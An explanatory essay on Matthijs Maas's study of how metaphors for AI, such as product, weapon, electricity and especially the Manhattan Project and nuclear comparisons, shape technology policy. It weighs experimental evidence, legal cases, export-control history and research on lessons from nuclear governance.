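# Matthijs Maas on metaphors for AI and what the Manhattan Project comparison implies

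## How metaphors influence technology policy, according to Maas

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often call it the new electricity, a black box, an alien mind or a weapon. Some call for a "Manhattan Project" to build it, after the secret US programme that made the atomic bomb during the Second World War. These comparisons make an unfamiliar technology easier to talk about. They also suggest what to worry about and who should be in charge, and scholars of technology law have long studied how such suggestions influence statutes, court rulings and government departments.

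Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, applies that line of study to AI. He is a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*. In 2023 the institute published a series of his literature reviews on AI governance, including *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors and Why They Matter for Policy*. In his first book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Oxford University Press, 2025), he argues that global institutions for AI will prove too static unless they adapt to changes in the technology, international law and politics. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book*, a mock interview with himself, Maas lists among the book's topics what can go wrong when courts use analogies to adapt the law faster.

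In *AI is Like…*, Maas wants people to notice when they are using analogies, how these affect the discussion, and which others they could have chosen. He doubts anyone could avoid analogies, and he neither argues against them nor picks the best of the 55 he catalogues. He thinks a metaphor can be more or less suitable for some purpose, but not really wrong.

Maas uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably, because people seem to process the two in similar ways. In his four-part working definition, an analogy is (1) a communicated framing of an AI issue that (2) describes the issue in terms that refer to a different phenomenon, technology or historical event, which (3) the speaker assumes is comparable in some technical, architectural, political or moral way that (4) matters for evaluating or responding to the issue. The second part includes historical events as well as technologies,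 so the comparison can be to a wartime programme such as the Manhattan Project as well as to electricity.

A frame is the way of seeing an issue that comes with a metaphor, including which problems stand out and which remedies look natural. Maas also uses the term "foundational metaphor" for one so deeply embedded in larger policy programmes that people may no longer notice it is a metaphor.

### Five stages

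Maas argues that metaphors influence a technology at five stages, the first of which is innovation. Investors, engineers and officials must decide which ideas to support before anyone knows what will work, and they use comparisons to judge what kind of thing they are looking at. His most striking example comes from the Soviet Union, where anti-American campaigns in the early 1950s attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the analogy between man and machine. The Soviet Union kept building computers because the state and the military valued the work. But Soviet scientists came to see computers as tools to think with rather than as thinking machines, and research moved towards managing large, complex systems. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until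 1987, four years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a $1 billion programme for "machines that think". It is hard to say how much of this the metaphor explains, because the philosophers' objection came alongside a political campaign that also targeted genetics and linguistics.

Metaphors can also help sustain work on a technology. Maas reports that after General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car, describing electric vehicles as a "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers and funders interested through a downturn.

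At the next stage, when researchers study a technology's effects, terms influence which disciplines take up a problem and what tools they bring. Maas's example is the analogy between software code and legal text, which encouraged legal scholars to examine what code means and does in society, as well as how it is written. This is the thinnest part of his account, with only one fairly mild example.

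Metaphors next affect whether anyone cares enough to regulate. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines emphasized the visceral injuries these weapons cause, which helped their campaigns. The same framing did less for the later campaign against "killer robots", so a vivid frame can evidently help a cause without being enough for it to succeed. Less vivid wording also affects the agenda. Which country is "ahead" in AI depends partly on what one counts as AI, and a term as loose as "ethical AI" lets groups that disagree about most things support the same programme.

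When officials draft policy, the way they frame AI affects which remedies they choose. If they treat AI as a "product", product safety law appears to fit. Maas points out that this framing misses risks that arise during development, before anything is on the market, and damage to fundamental rights that does not look like consumer harm. Similarly, someone who proposes an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, or on the particle physics laboratory CERN, has already likened AI to what those organisations deal with, perhaps without meaning to.

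The last stage is legislation and the courts. Legal reasoning relies heavily on analogy, especially in common law countries. Extending an existing rule to a new case is easier than writing a new one, and it avoids a dispute over first principles. Maas describes the copyright suits over the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, in which the plaintiffs called the systems sophisticated "collage tools" that store compressed copies of artists' work. Critics replied that the models store no such copies and are closer to an "art inspector" who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The collage metaphor implies that the companies are copying, while the inspector metaphor implies that copyright law may not apply to the training at all, or may excuse it as fair use.

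A similar choice arises under Section 230, the US provision that shields online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker might claim some of that protection if the chatbot resembles a search engine, but is responsible for the chatbot's output if a court sees it as producing its own content. The comparison affects the outcome most directly here, because legal categories carry consequences. Companies plainly understand this. Social media firms, for example, have resisted the label "media companies" and prefer to be called "technology companies".

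### The case of cyberspace

Maas's best example of a metaphor that changed institutions comes from the internet. He quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof on three names for it. "World Wide Web" suggests something that grew organically, with no obvious role for a regulator. "Information Superhighway" suggests speed, commerce, and a road network that is nationally funded and federally regulated, while "Cyberspace" suggests a place.

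For more than a decade, the US military took that last name literally and treated the internet and related systems as a "domain" of conflict, alongside land, sea, air and outer space. Armed forces hold, patrol and defend domains, so a new domain seems to need its own forces and command. According to Maas, the framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command, and affected how states and lawyers have since applied international law to cyber operations. Had officials thought of insecure networks mainly as a public health problem or as defective goods, a civilian agency would have seemed the natural choice to deal with them.

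This is a good example of a foundational metaphor, since hardly anyone who says "cyberspace" now hears a comparison in it. It is weaker evidence that metaphors cause policy. A military with networks to defend would probably have organised to defend them even without the word. The word did not dictate the policy either because, as Crootof notes, one can also understand cyberspace as a new and separate frontier, which is nearly the opposite of the Pentagon's view of it as another jurisdiction under state control. A metaphor that suits an institution's existing habits may serve as much to justify what it was already going to do as to motivate it.

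### Beasts, viruses and a disputed experiment

Case histories cannot easily settle that question, but experiments can help because researchers can change only the metaphor. Maas cites the best known of these experiments, from *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011). In it, 485 students read a short report on rising crime in a fictional city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in its neighbourhoods, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing its neighbourhoods. The crime figures were identical. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. Most of the others proposed social reform. Only 15 students named the metaphor when asked which part of the report had influenced them most, and nearly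 all the others named the statistics.

In a follow-up experiment that reduced the metaphor to one word, the gap was still 71% to 54%. It disappeared when participants instead gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, so the word alone was not enough to produce it. In another experiment, participants chose which aspect of the problem to investigate, and the metaphor influenced their choice when it came at the start of the report but not at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky took this to mean that a metaphor organises the information that comes after it.

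Maas adds the caveat that most people gave law-and-order answers under both metaphors, though the majority was smaller under "virus". This holds for the figures above, but less well for the one-word experiment once the researchers separated people who wanted police officers to prevent crime from those who wanted them to catch criminals. Counted that way, a majority of the beast group (59%) favored enforcement, but only 37% of the virus group did.

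Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), however, found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, one run in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a plain version ("crime is a problem"), and in the first two experiments they also asked for people's preferences before the reading. In the largest, with 1,026 participants, they scored people's top two policy choices from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement), and the averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the plain version. Simply reading about crime did shift preferences toward enforcement. In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 after.

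Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied the following year in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), tracing the failure largely to one answer option, "develop neighborhood watch programs". People had rated this option as leaning towards enforcement in 2011, but by 2014 a new sample rated it as leaning towards reform, so the old scoring put it in the wrong category. After they reclassified the option and pooled the largest Steen experiment with a new one of their own, 34.0% of people who read the beast metaphor chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read the virus metaphor.

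Rescoring data after a null result invites suspicion, even when there is a decent reason for it, and under the old scoring the pooled effect was in the opposite direction. A second new experiment is more convincing because it dropped the contested option. When people could choose only street patrols or education reform, 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor.

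Metaphors probably do have an effect, but a much smaller one than the 18 points of 2011. The two results are hard to compare directly because the questions changed from open-ended to fixed options. The 2011 paper described the effect of metaphors as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In the two-option experiment, the parties differed by about 22 points, while changing the metaphor made a difference of less than 8.

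### Experiments on AI

Most adults already have views on crime. People know less about AI, so a comparison might influence their views on it more. Few experiments test this directly.

The closest study is FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which drew on three online surveys of 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023. The researchers showed people short messages about AI and bias, then measured their understanding of AI and their support for policies to prevent harm. One message was based on the idea that AI amplifies society's biases. In interviews, the researchers also tried metaphors involving steroids, a telescope and a rigged game. The analysis compared people who read each message with a group that read nothing. Given the Steen experiments, this is an obvious weakness, because reading about biased AI in any words could shift people's views.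 The FrameWorks Institute recommends that people who communicate about AI keep it distinct from human intelligence and stress the part humans play in designing and operating it.

Other studies vary the message without using a metaphor. In a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that a positive account of AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test on 1,063 people in which risks to jobs and children were the most mobilising and existential risk the least, across all demographic groups. An older survey experiment on a US–China arms race, in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, found that most messages barely changed preferences, but one produced a 27% drop in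 agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. Emphasis can shift opinion on AI policy, at least right after people read the message. It is still unclear whether a metaphor adds anything to a plain statement of the same point.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also studied the metaphors people come up with themselves. For *From tools to thieves*, they asked about 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and sorted the answers into 20 dominant metaphors. These metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human-like the answers made AI sound, predicted people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. The survey doesn't show whether the metaphors shaped these attitudes or the reverse, and it didn't measure views on policy.

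### From opinion to policy

All of this evidence concerns the public, and there is less evidence about policymakers. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes a study in which narratives about AI persuaded legislators as much as expert information did. That suggests lawmakers are no more immune to narratives than anyone else. However, the narratives were discussions of social, ethical and economic impacts rather than metaphors as such, and a legislator who finds a story persuasive may still not vote for a bill. Maas mentions a survey finding that policymakers tend to define AI by its likeness to human performance, while researchers tend to define it by technical function. Those who ran the survey suspect that the human comparison primes policy towards future threats. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*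 (2026) argues that human-like language shifts perceived responsibility away from developers and the institutions that deploy AI. Both effects are plausible, but neither is a measured effect on a law.

Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, sees a wider problem in research on political metaphors. Scholars disagree about what a "frame" is, and they can make claims about public debate seem more authoritative by citing experiments from other fields that may have tested something else. The warning applies to any argument that uses the Addison experiments to explain Cyber Command. Those experiments isolate a cause but measure only opinions formed minutes earlier. Maas's cases involve real institutions, but nobody can rerun them with a different word. The closest his report comes to a comparison is its account of the Soviet Union and the United States, which had different ideas of what a computer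 was but also differed in almost everything else.

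## The competing metaphors for AI and how to compare them

Courts and agencies usually choose between two or three rival metaphors, but many more are in use. In his Institute for Law & AI report, Maas lists 55 that experts, policymakers and the public have applied to AI. He sorts them into five themes: what AI is (a brain, a trick), how it works (an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (an animal, a slave), what they use it for (a judge, a companion) and what side effects it has (a pollutant). For each metaphor, he notes what it would lead policymakers to focus on, but he doesn't record how often people use it or whether it has influenced any law.

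These eight would take policy in quite different directions:

| Metaphor | Theme | What Maas thinks it stresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field of science | What AI is | Sound methods, replicable results, openness over secrecy |
| Product | What AI is | Business as usual, procurement, product safety rules |
| Black box | What AI is | Opacity, loss of human control, weak accountability |
| Agent | How AI works | Responses to incentives, conflicts between an agent's goals and its principal's, harmful interactions among agents |
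| Weapon | What people use AI for | Laws of war, human dignity, proliferation, terror attacks |
| Critical strategic asset (nuclear weapons) | What people use AI for | "Geopolitical impacts; state development races; global proliferation" |
| Generally enabling technology (electricity) | What people use AI for | Uses across all sectors, the value of capital against labour, inequality |
| Global priority for shared good | What people use AI for | Global public goods, sharing of benefits and access |

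Everything in the nuclear entry concerns relations between states. An official who thinks of AI this way will want to know which country is ahead and which others might catch up. Someone who thinks of AI as electricity will care more about which industries adopt it and who gains. The nuclear entry conflicts most sharply with the shared-good entry. If a poorer country acquires advanced AI, that counts as proliferation under the nuclear metaphor but as success under the shared-good metaphor.

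The weapon and nuclear entries both cover proliferation, but the weapon entry also covers how people use AI, including whether a system complies with the laws of war. The Manhattan Project is not in the catalogue, although it would fit Maas's definition of an analogy.

*Metaphors for AI*, Brigitte Nerlich's survey of recent studies for Making Science Public, describes another way to sort the metaphors, on a scale of how human-like they make AI sound, from a "calculator for words" through a "clueless intern" to genies and golems. Nerlich thinks Maas's taxonomy stands out because it spells out what each metaphor implies for policy. The scale may be better for tracing responsibility. She cites a study of radiology which argues that calling AI an "assistant" or "ally" lets responsibility shift away from the radiologist, while calling it a "tool" keeps the radiologist responsible. But the scale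 has no obvious place for comparisons to nuclear weapons.

In a later post, Making Science Public (2025) lists "nuclear bomb" with Pandora's box among the early, mostly generic warnings about AI, and calls it dramatic but vague. That seems fair for the bomb as an image of danger, but less fair for the comparison in Maas's catalogue, which raises the fairly specific problems of races and proliferation.

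### One decision under four frames

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so they could secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Maas's report dates from 2023, so what follows applies his catalogue to this decision and is not his own analysis.

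Maas describes two framings that people have used to oppose attempts to hold back risky AI systems. One treats AI as open science, in which researchers should share findings whatever the risks. On that view, Anthropic should have released Mythos, or at least published enough for outsiders to test its claims. This view is more appealing because Epoch AI is uncertain how large the gain in finding flaws is, and independent researchers with full access might have settled that question.

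The other framing is cybersecurity, where sharing information can help defenders. A researcher who finds a software flaw commonly tells the maker first and publishes once there is a patch. Giving Mythos to defenders first follows roughly the same order. The comparison is imperfect because a patch fixes one flaw, while Mythos can help exploit many, including some that nobody has found yet.

Maas also warns that disclosure may not favour defenders in AI as it traditionally has in software security. AI may exploit social weaknesses, which are much harder to "patch", if they can be patched at all. This concern applies more to AI-written propaganda or fraud than to Mythos, which targets software. Even with software, though, some owners install patches late or never, and a general release of Mythos would give attackers the same model as defenders.

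Someone who sees Mythos as a product would ask whether it is safe to sell. They would want Anthropic to test it, add safeguards and accept liability if those fail. In June 2026, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. A product regulator would be familiar with this process. But Mythos posed a risk before anyone could buy it, because a thief or an insider could have misused it. Maas criticizes the product frame for missing risks during development.

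If Mythos is a strategic asset, the decision about who gets it hardly belongs to Anthropic. The government would decide, probably favouring its own agencies and allies, and would worry most about theft by rival states. It would also have little reason to allow a general release two months later. Actual policy moved only a short way in this direction. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that by mid-2026 cybersecurity concerns had led the Trump administration to provide for government scrutiny of leading models before release, though the scheme was voluntary.

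Only the open-science view clearly counts against the April restriction. The other three could all justify it, but they differ on who should decide and when the restriction should end. A security researcher would end it once defenders have had time to patch, and a product regulator would end it once the safeguards work, while a government guarding a strategic asset might never end it.

### Analogies that nobody examined

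Maas is mainly concerned about unreflexive analogies, which people adopt without asking what they leave out or what else they could have chosen. Settling on one analogy hides the alternatives, each of which would suggest different things to regulate. An analogy can also miss a key trait of the technology, suggest traits it doesn't have, or stop people from understanding it on its own terms. Maas argues that once an unsuitable analogy is entrenched, it can lead to ineffective or even dangerous laws.

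He illustrates the problem with metaphors for data. If data is oil, it belongs to whoever extracts it, and nobody needs to ask where it came from or whether the company should have taken it. If it is sunlight, everyone should be able to use it, which plays down individual privacy. Treating data as a public utility suggests public investment and new institutions to manage it, while treating it as labour gives ownership rights to the people who generate it. A legislator who has only heard that data is the new oil may not realise that ownership is an open question.

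Plain legal definitions carry the same danger as metaphors, because they can also fix a picture of a technology that later stops being accurate. Maas calls the result "governance misspecification". *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the same institute, explains that lawmakers often can't write a rule's purpose directly into the rule, so they use a proxy that is easier to check. The rule is misspecified when the proxy no longer serves the purpose. For example, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send missiles into an orbital path and bring them down before they completed a full orbit, which the treaty did not forbid.

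US export controls on supercomputers had this problem for years. They were meant to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons, and they used speed as a proxy, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1991, any machine above 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer. On his Substack, criticalmaas, Maas mentions a footnote in his book that traces six revisions of the threshold in under a decade, up to 85,000 MTOPS by 2001.

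The two end points are not quite comparable. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes 195 MTOPS as a general threshold for needing an export licence, and dates it to 1992. The 85,000 figure was the limit for exports without an individual licence to a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The equivalent limit for that group in 1996 was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, so the like-for-like rise was twelvefold in about five years. That is still a large rise for a rule meant to identify exceptional machines. By 2004, new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

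Raising the limit couldn't fix the rule's deeper fault, which was that it applied to individual machines. That made sense when there were only a few supercomputers in the world and US firms made nearly all of them, but buyers then learned to link many ordinary computers together. GAO's *Export Controls*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that people had reached up to 70,000 MTOPS this way when the licence threshold for countries of concern was 28,000. The government did not drop MTOPS until 2006.

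"Frontier" is a similar term in AI policy, and one of Maas's 55 metaphors. He thinks it suggests danger and opportunity, and perhaps a wild space with little oversight. According to the misspecification article, policy proposals use it to mean something like highly capable models that could severely threaten public safety. A rule about frontier models would miss less capable or more specialised models that might also be dangerous.

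Defining the frontier by a numerical threshold raises the supercomputer problem again. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But training keeps getting cheaper and more efficient. The cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Over time, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer exceptional and misses capable ones that needed less computing power.

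### Five questions, and whether a metaphor can be wrong

Maas wants people to have a better process for choosing and reviewing metaphors, and proposes that they start with five sets of questions:

1. Which foundational metaphors does this discussion use, what features do they focus on, and do those features matter in the way the metaphors present them?
2. What other metaphors could have been chosen for the same features?
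3. Which aspects of AI do these metaphors bring to the foreground, and do they capture them well?
4. Which features do they obscure, and with what consequences?
5. What do the different metaphors imply for regulation, including which coalitions they help or hinder, which problems and solutions they highlight, and which existing institutions they put in charge?

The five questions make it harder to use an analogy without thinking, but they don't determine which one to use. Two people could answer them all honestly and still disagree about whether to treat Mythos as a product or a strategic asset. This fits Maas's view that metaphors are more or less suitable, rather than right or wrong.

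Other writers are less tolerant of such analogies. Matthew Barnett, in *Against most AI risk analogies*, accepts that analogies can help explain an idea but argues that people constantly mistake them for arguments and come to believe they rest on a credible model of AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear comparison as conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology. The AI researcher Stella Biderman, quoted by Nerlich (2024), objects to it mainly because it misleads policymakers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that compared language models with their users in behaviour, internal representations and experience, and concluded that calling a model someone's "digital twin" is unjustified.

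Maas's position is more compatible with such objections than it seems. He defines an analogy as including an assumption that two things are comparable in some relevant way, and that assumption can be false. He also accepts that analogies can mislead by implying characteristics that don't exist, and his third question is whether a metaphor captures its chosen features well. In the image-generator lawsuits, whether a model stores copies of artists' work is a question of fact. If it doesn't, "collage tool" misdescribes what the model stores, even if it expresses the artists' grievance well.

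Not every mismatch justifies rejecting a comparison, though. Kohler's *Analysis of key AI analogies* compares AI with seven precedents, including electricity and nuclear fission, across more than 50 dimensions relevant to governance. It finds that none matches AI closely, so rejecting every imperfect analogy would leave none to use. A better test is whether the policy conclusion depends on the point where the comparison fails. For example, the difference between a single software flaw and a model that exploits many matters a great deal to the argument that Mythos will be harmless once today's flaws are patched, but much less to the argument that defenders should get access first.

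Trying to describe AI accurately without analogy doesn't seem to work either. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) blames faulty metaphors for contradictory AI policies and warns of an "analogy trap". It proposes instead to treat AI as a "societal actor" alongside states, firms and individuals. The paper denies that this makes AI human-like, but the proposal is still a comparison, which supports Maas's doubt that anyone can do without comparisons.

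### Who gets to choose

Chesterman reviews Maas's book, not the metaphors report. He counts more than 400 uses of "we" and objects that the word hides who can act. States can regulate markets and restrict chip exports, while a few private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. States and firms may have little reason to use these different powers for a common purpose. Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, makes the related complaint that the book discusses only tangentially who gains and who loses from each reform.

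Much the same objection applies to the metaphors report. In his second question, Maas asks what other metaphors "could have been chosen" but not who made the choice. He comes closer in his fifth, where he asks which coalitions and institutions a metaphor helps, but that concerns the metaphor's effects rather than who promoted it. Some groups plainly have more influence over the choice than others. When Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft set up an industry body on AI safety, they called it the Frontier Model Forum, and the British government used the same word for its Frontier AI Taskforce.

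A sixth useful question is who is promoting the metaphor and what they stand to gain. A promoter's interest is a good reason to check the facts behind the comparison more carefully, but it doesn't show that the comparison is false, since a company may benefit from an accurate one.

Critics can also popularize a metaphor, so power alone doesn't decide which ones spread. "Stochastic parrot", the linguist Emily Bender's term for a system that strings words together without understanding them, has spread from academic work into public debate. It is less clear that critics can get their metaphors into law. Nerlich reports that researchers who studied the EU's AI Act found mostly bland metaphors, such as "journey" and "tool".

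## What Maas and others draw from nuclear history

Many people use the bomb as a metaphor for AI, and Maas includes it in his catalogue. Others study how governments and scientists dealt with nuclear weapons and ask whether those successes and failures could guide AI policy. Maas has done this himself since at least 2018. *Advanced AI Governance*, another of his literature reviews for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), treats historical cases as a source of indirect guidance, alongside theory and abstract models.

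The nuclear metaphor persuades people only to the extent that AI seems like a bomb. A historical case can be informative even if the two technologies have little in common, as long as the cause of its outcome also applies to AI. For example, if a nuclear treaty failed because rivals distrusted each other, its relevance to AI depends on whether today's rivals also distrust each other, and hardly at all on the technical differences between software and uranium.

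### Three lessons for military AI

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence* (2019), Maas looks to nuclear history because many observers expected states to race to deploy military AI. He argues that norms can slow proliferation once institutions support them, and that organised groups of experts can bring about arms control. He also argues that military AI will remain so prone to accidents that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

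The nuclear record fits the claim about norms fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today only nine do. Nearly every other state has promised not to acquire them under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, takes up Maas's argument and suggests that a similar stigma could discourage dangerous AI practices. But other factors also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium is slow and expensive, and some states relied on an ally's nuclear weapons instead of building their own. A weapon that many states wanted evidently need not spread everywhere, though it is hard to say how much norms contributed to limiting this one.

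Maas cites a 1992 study by the political scientist Emanuel Adler on the influence of experts. Adler described how American strategists and scientists developed the theory of nuclear arms control, including the idea that missile defences could make both superpowers less safe by pushing each to build more missiles. Their ideas spread to the Soviet Union and shaped the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, from which the United States withdrew in 2002.

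McNamara contrasts nuclear scientists, who worked on government programmes, with AI experts, who are closer to commercial interests that could distort what they say about safety. He still credits experts with helping to move the Biden administration from voluntary guidelines to the binding rules of the 2023 executive order. The order was later revoked, which suggests that experts may find it easier to get a policy adopted than to keep it in place. In his 2025 book, Maas sees expert communities as a bridge between research and regulators, but Rayón-Viña objects that he doesn't explore who would fund or oversee their work.

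Maas had set out the argument about accidents a year earlier, in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018). The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of "normal accidents" after the meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Such accidents happen in systems so complex that operators can't see how the parts interact, and so tightly coupled that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. In the US nuclear forces, warning satellites, bombers on airborne alert and command posts were so tightly linked that small faults and errors could grow into major false alarms.

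Maas argues that many AI systems are faster and more opaque than nuclear weapons systems. Extra safeguards can make things worse because each adds another part that can fail and because people come to trust automated systems too much. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot air defences shot down friendly aircraft even though human operators were nominally in control.

Human control seemed to work in the Cold War, when nobody launched a nuclear attack in response to a false alarm. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* attributes this largely to the time commanders had to check a warning of a missile attack, which was as much as 30 minutes. Maas's doubts about human control are most convincing where AI removes that time, as in air defence or cyber conflict. He accepts that people can catch errors in slower decisions, such as criminal sentencing, and that rivals may share safety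 lessons in fields such as healthcare, where everyone wants reliable systems.

Maas also accepts large differences between the technologies. In the 2018 paper he says that, scientifically, AI is profoundly different from nuclear weapons, and he compares only how the systems operate. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that in the 2019 article Maas declines to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons, and acknowledges that AI is hard to verify. This difficulty limits what arms control history can teach, because satellites could count missile sites but can't see what software a drone is running.

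### Weapons that nobody built

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas asks whether states could decide not to build a technology at all. Sceptics expect military and economic competition to make this impossible. They argue that if one country or company holds back, a less scrupulous one will go ahead.

Maas replies with a long list of technologies that people delayed or gave up, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. States undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. The list also includes firearms, which Japan banned for 250 years, and an early Soviet internet, which a committee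 cancelled.

He thinks people underestimate how often this happens. They remember terrible weapons and failed treaties, but pay little attention to technologies that were never built. When they do notice an abandoned project, they may assume that it would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it could have.

Maas is probably right about this bias, but his own list is biased too. He looked for cases of restraint and didn't compare them with technologies that governments tried and failed to stop, so we can't use the list to estimate how often restraint succeeds. The motives also vary widely. Some projects ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, and Maas finds only a few where the reason seems to have been genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. In other cases, restraint only delayed the technology.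 For example, DARPA cancelled its programme for "machines that think" in the early 1990s, but AI still arrived later.

The count of nuclear programmes is better evidence because it includes the programmes that succeeded. If nine of the 31 to 38 belong to today's nuclear powers, then more than 70% ended without a lasting arsenal. However, the total includes programmes that states merely considered, which are easy to abandon. Most of the states that gave up were also followers, since the United States and the Soviet Union already had the bomb. The count is therefore more encouraging about how far a dangerous technology will spread than about whether the leaders will race. The leaders gave up death dust and Teller's giant bomb, but they had plenty of other nuclear weapons.

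Maas mentions a harder case in his later work. On criticalmaas, he describes a footnote about the Soviet hydrogen bomb in his 2025 book. In his account, the Soviet project seems to have rested on independent breakthroughs and might have succeeded even if the United States had never pursued a hydrogen bomb. American restraint might then have left the Soviet Union as the only country with the weapon, which is what sceptics of restraint fear about AI.

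Maas wants people to be less pessimistic about restraint without expecting it. He points out that AI lacks several features that helped restraint in the past. Developers of some abandoned technologies faced a long and uncertain path with no profitable uses along the way, while AI companies can sell each new model. Single institutions often controlled the earlier projects, and some of those projects faced strong public aversion.

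He lists influencing how policymakers see AI among the ways law might still encourage restraint, so the choice of metaphor could affect whether states hold back. The abstract of his 2025 book, in LawAI's *OUP Book*, still describes AI's trajectory as "not preordained" and its governance as a human choice. The historical cases support that claim because they show that competition doesn't always lead to deployment, but they don't establish how likely restraint is with AI.

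### What 43 studies use nuclear history for

Maas is one of many researchers who work this way. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works on AI and nuclear governance, screened their titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up their reference lists. To qualify, a work had to focus on AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, and those that made no recommendations for AI. The 43 that remained fall into four problem areas:

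| Problem area | Nuclear history used | One lesson for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early development of transformative technologies | From the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first plans for international control | A crisis can briefly make radical proposals politically possible |
| International security and strategy | Deterrence, the Cold War arms race, safety cooperation between rivals | Sharing complex safety technology requires a high degree of trust |
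| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the NPT, arms control treaties | Inspectors may find chips easier to monitor than software |
| Domestic safety regulation | Licensing, liability and incident reporting in nuclear power | Developers should have to show that risks stay below set limits |

Researchers are most optimistic about domestic safety, where they hope to adapt proven methods from nuclear power. Maas's work on accidents is a reason for caution, since the theory he uses began with an accident at a nuclear power plant.

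Hatz's main finding is that the analogy has three uses that don't depend on close similarity. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence and strategic stability, that help researchers describe competition over AI and how it differs from the Cold War. It provides examples of approaches to avoid, either because they failed or because they wouldn't transfer to AI. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because leaders once seriously considered giving control of atomic energy to an international body.

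Hatz's choice of works probably makes the analogy look better than it is, because authors who look for lessons in nuclear history will usually find some. The review is a good guide to what careful researchers do with the comparison, but we can't learn from it how often the comparison misleads or whether officials use it with the same care.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most common objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likens it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Few states would agree to go without AI, even though most agreed to go without nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also includes arguments that traditional arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people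 across most intellectual work. One proposed alternative is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications, but this would be hard if the same model serves both.

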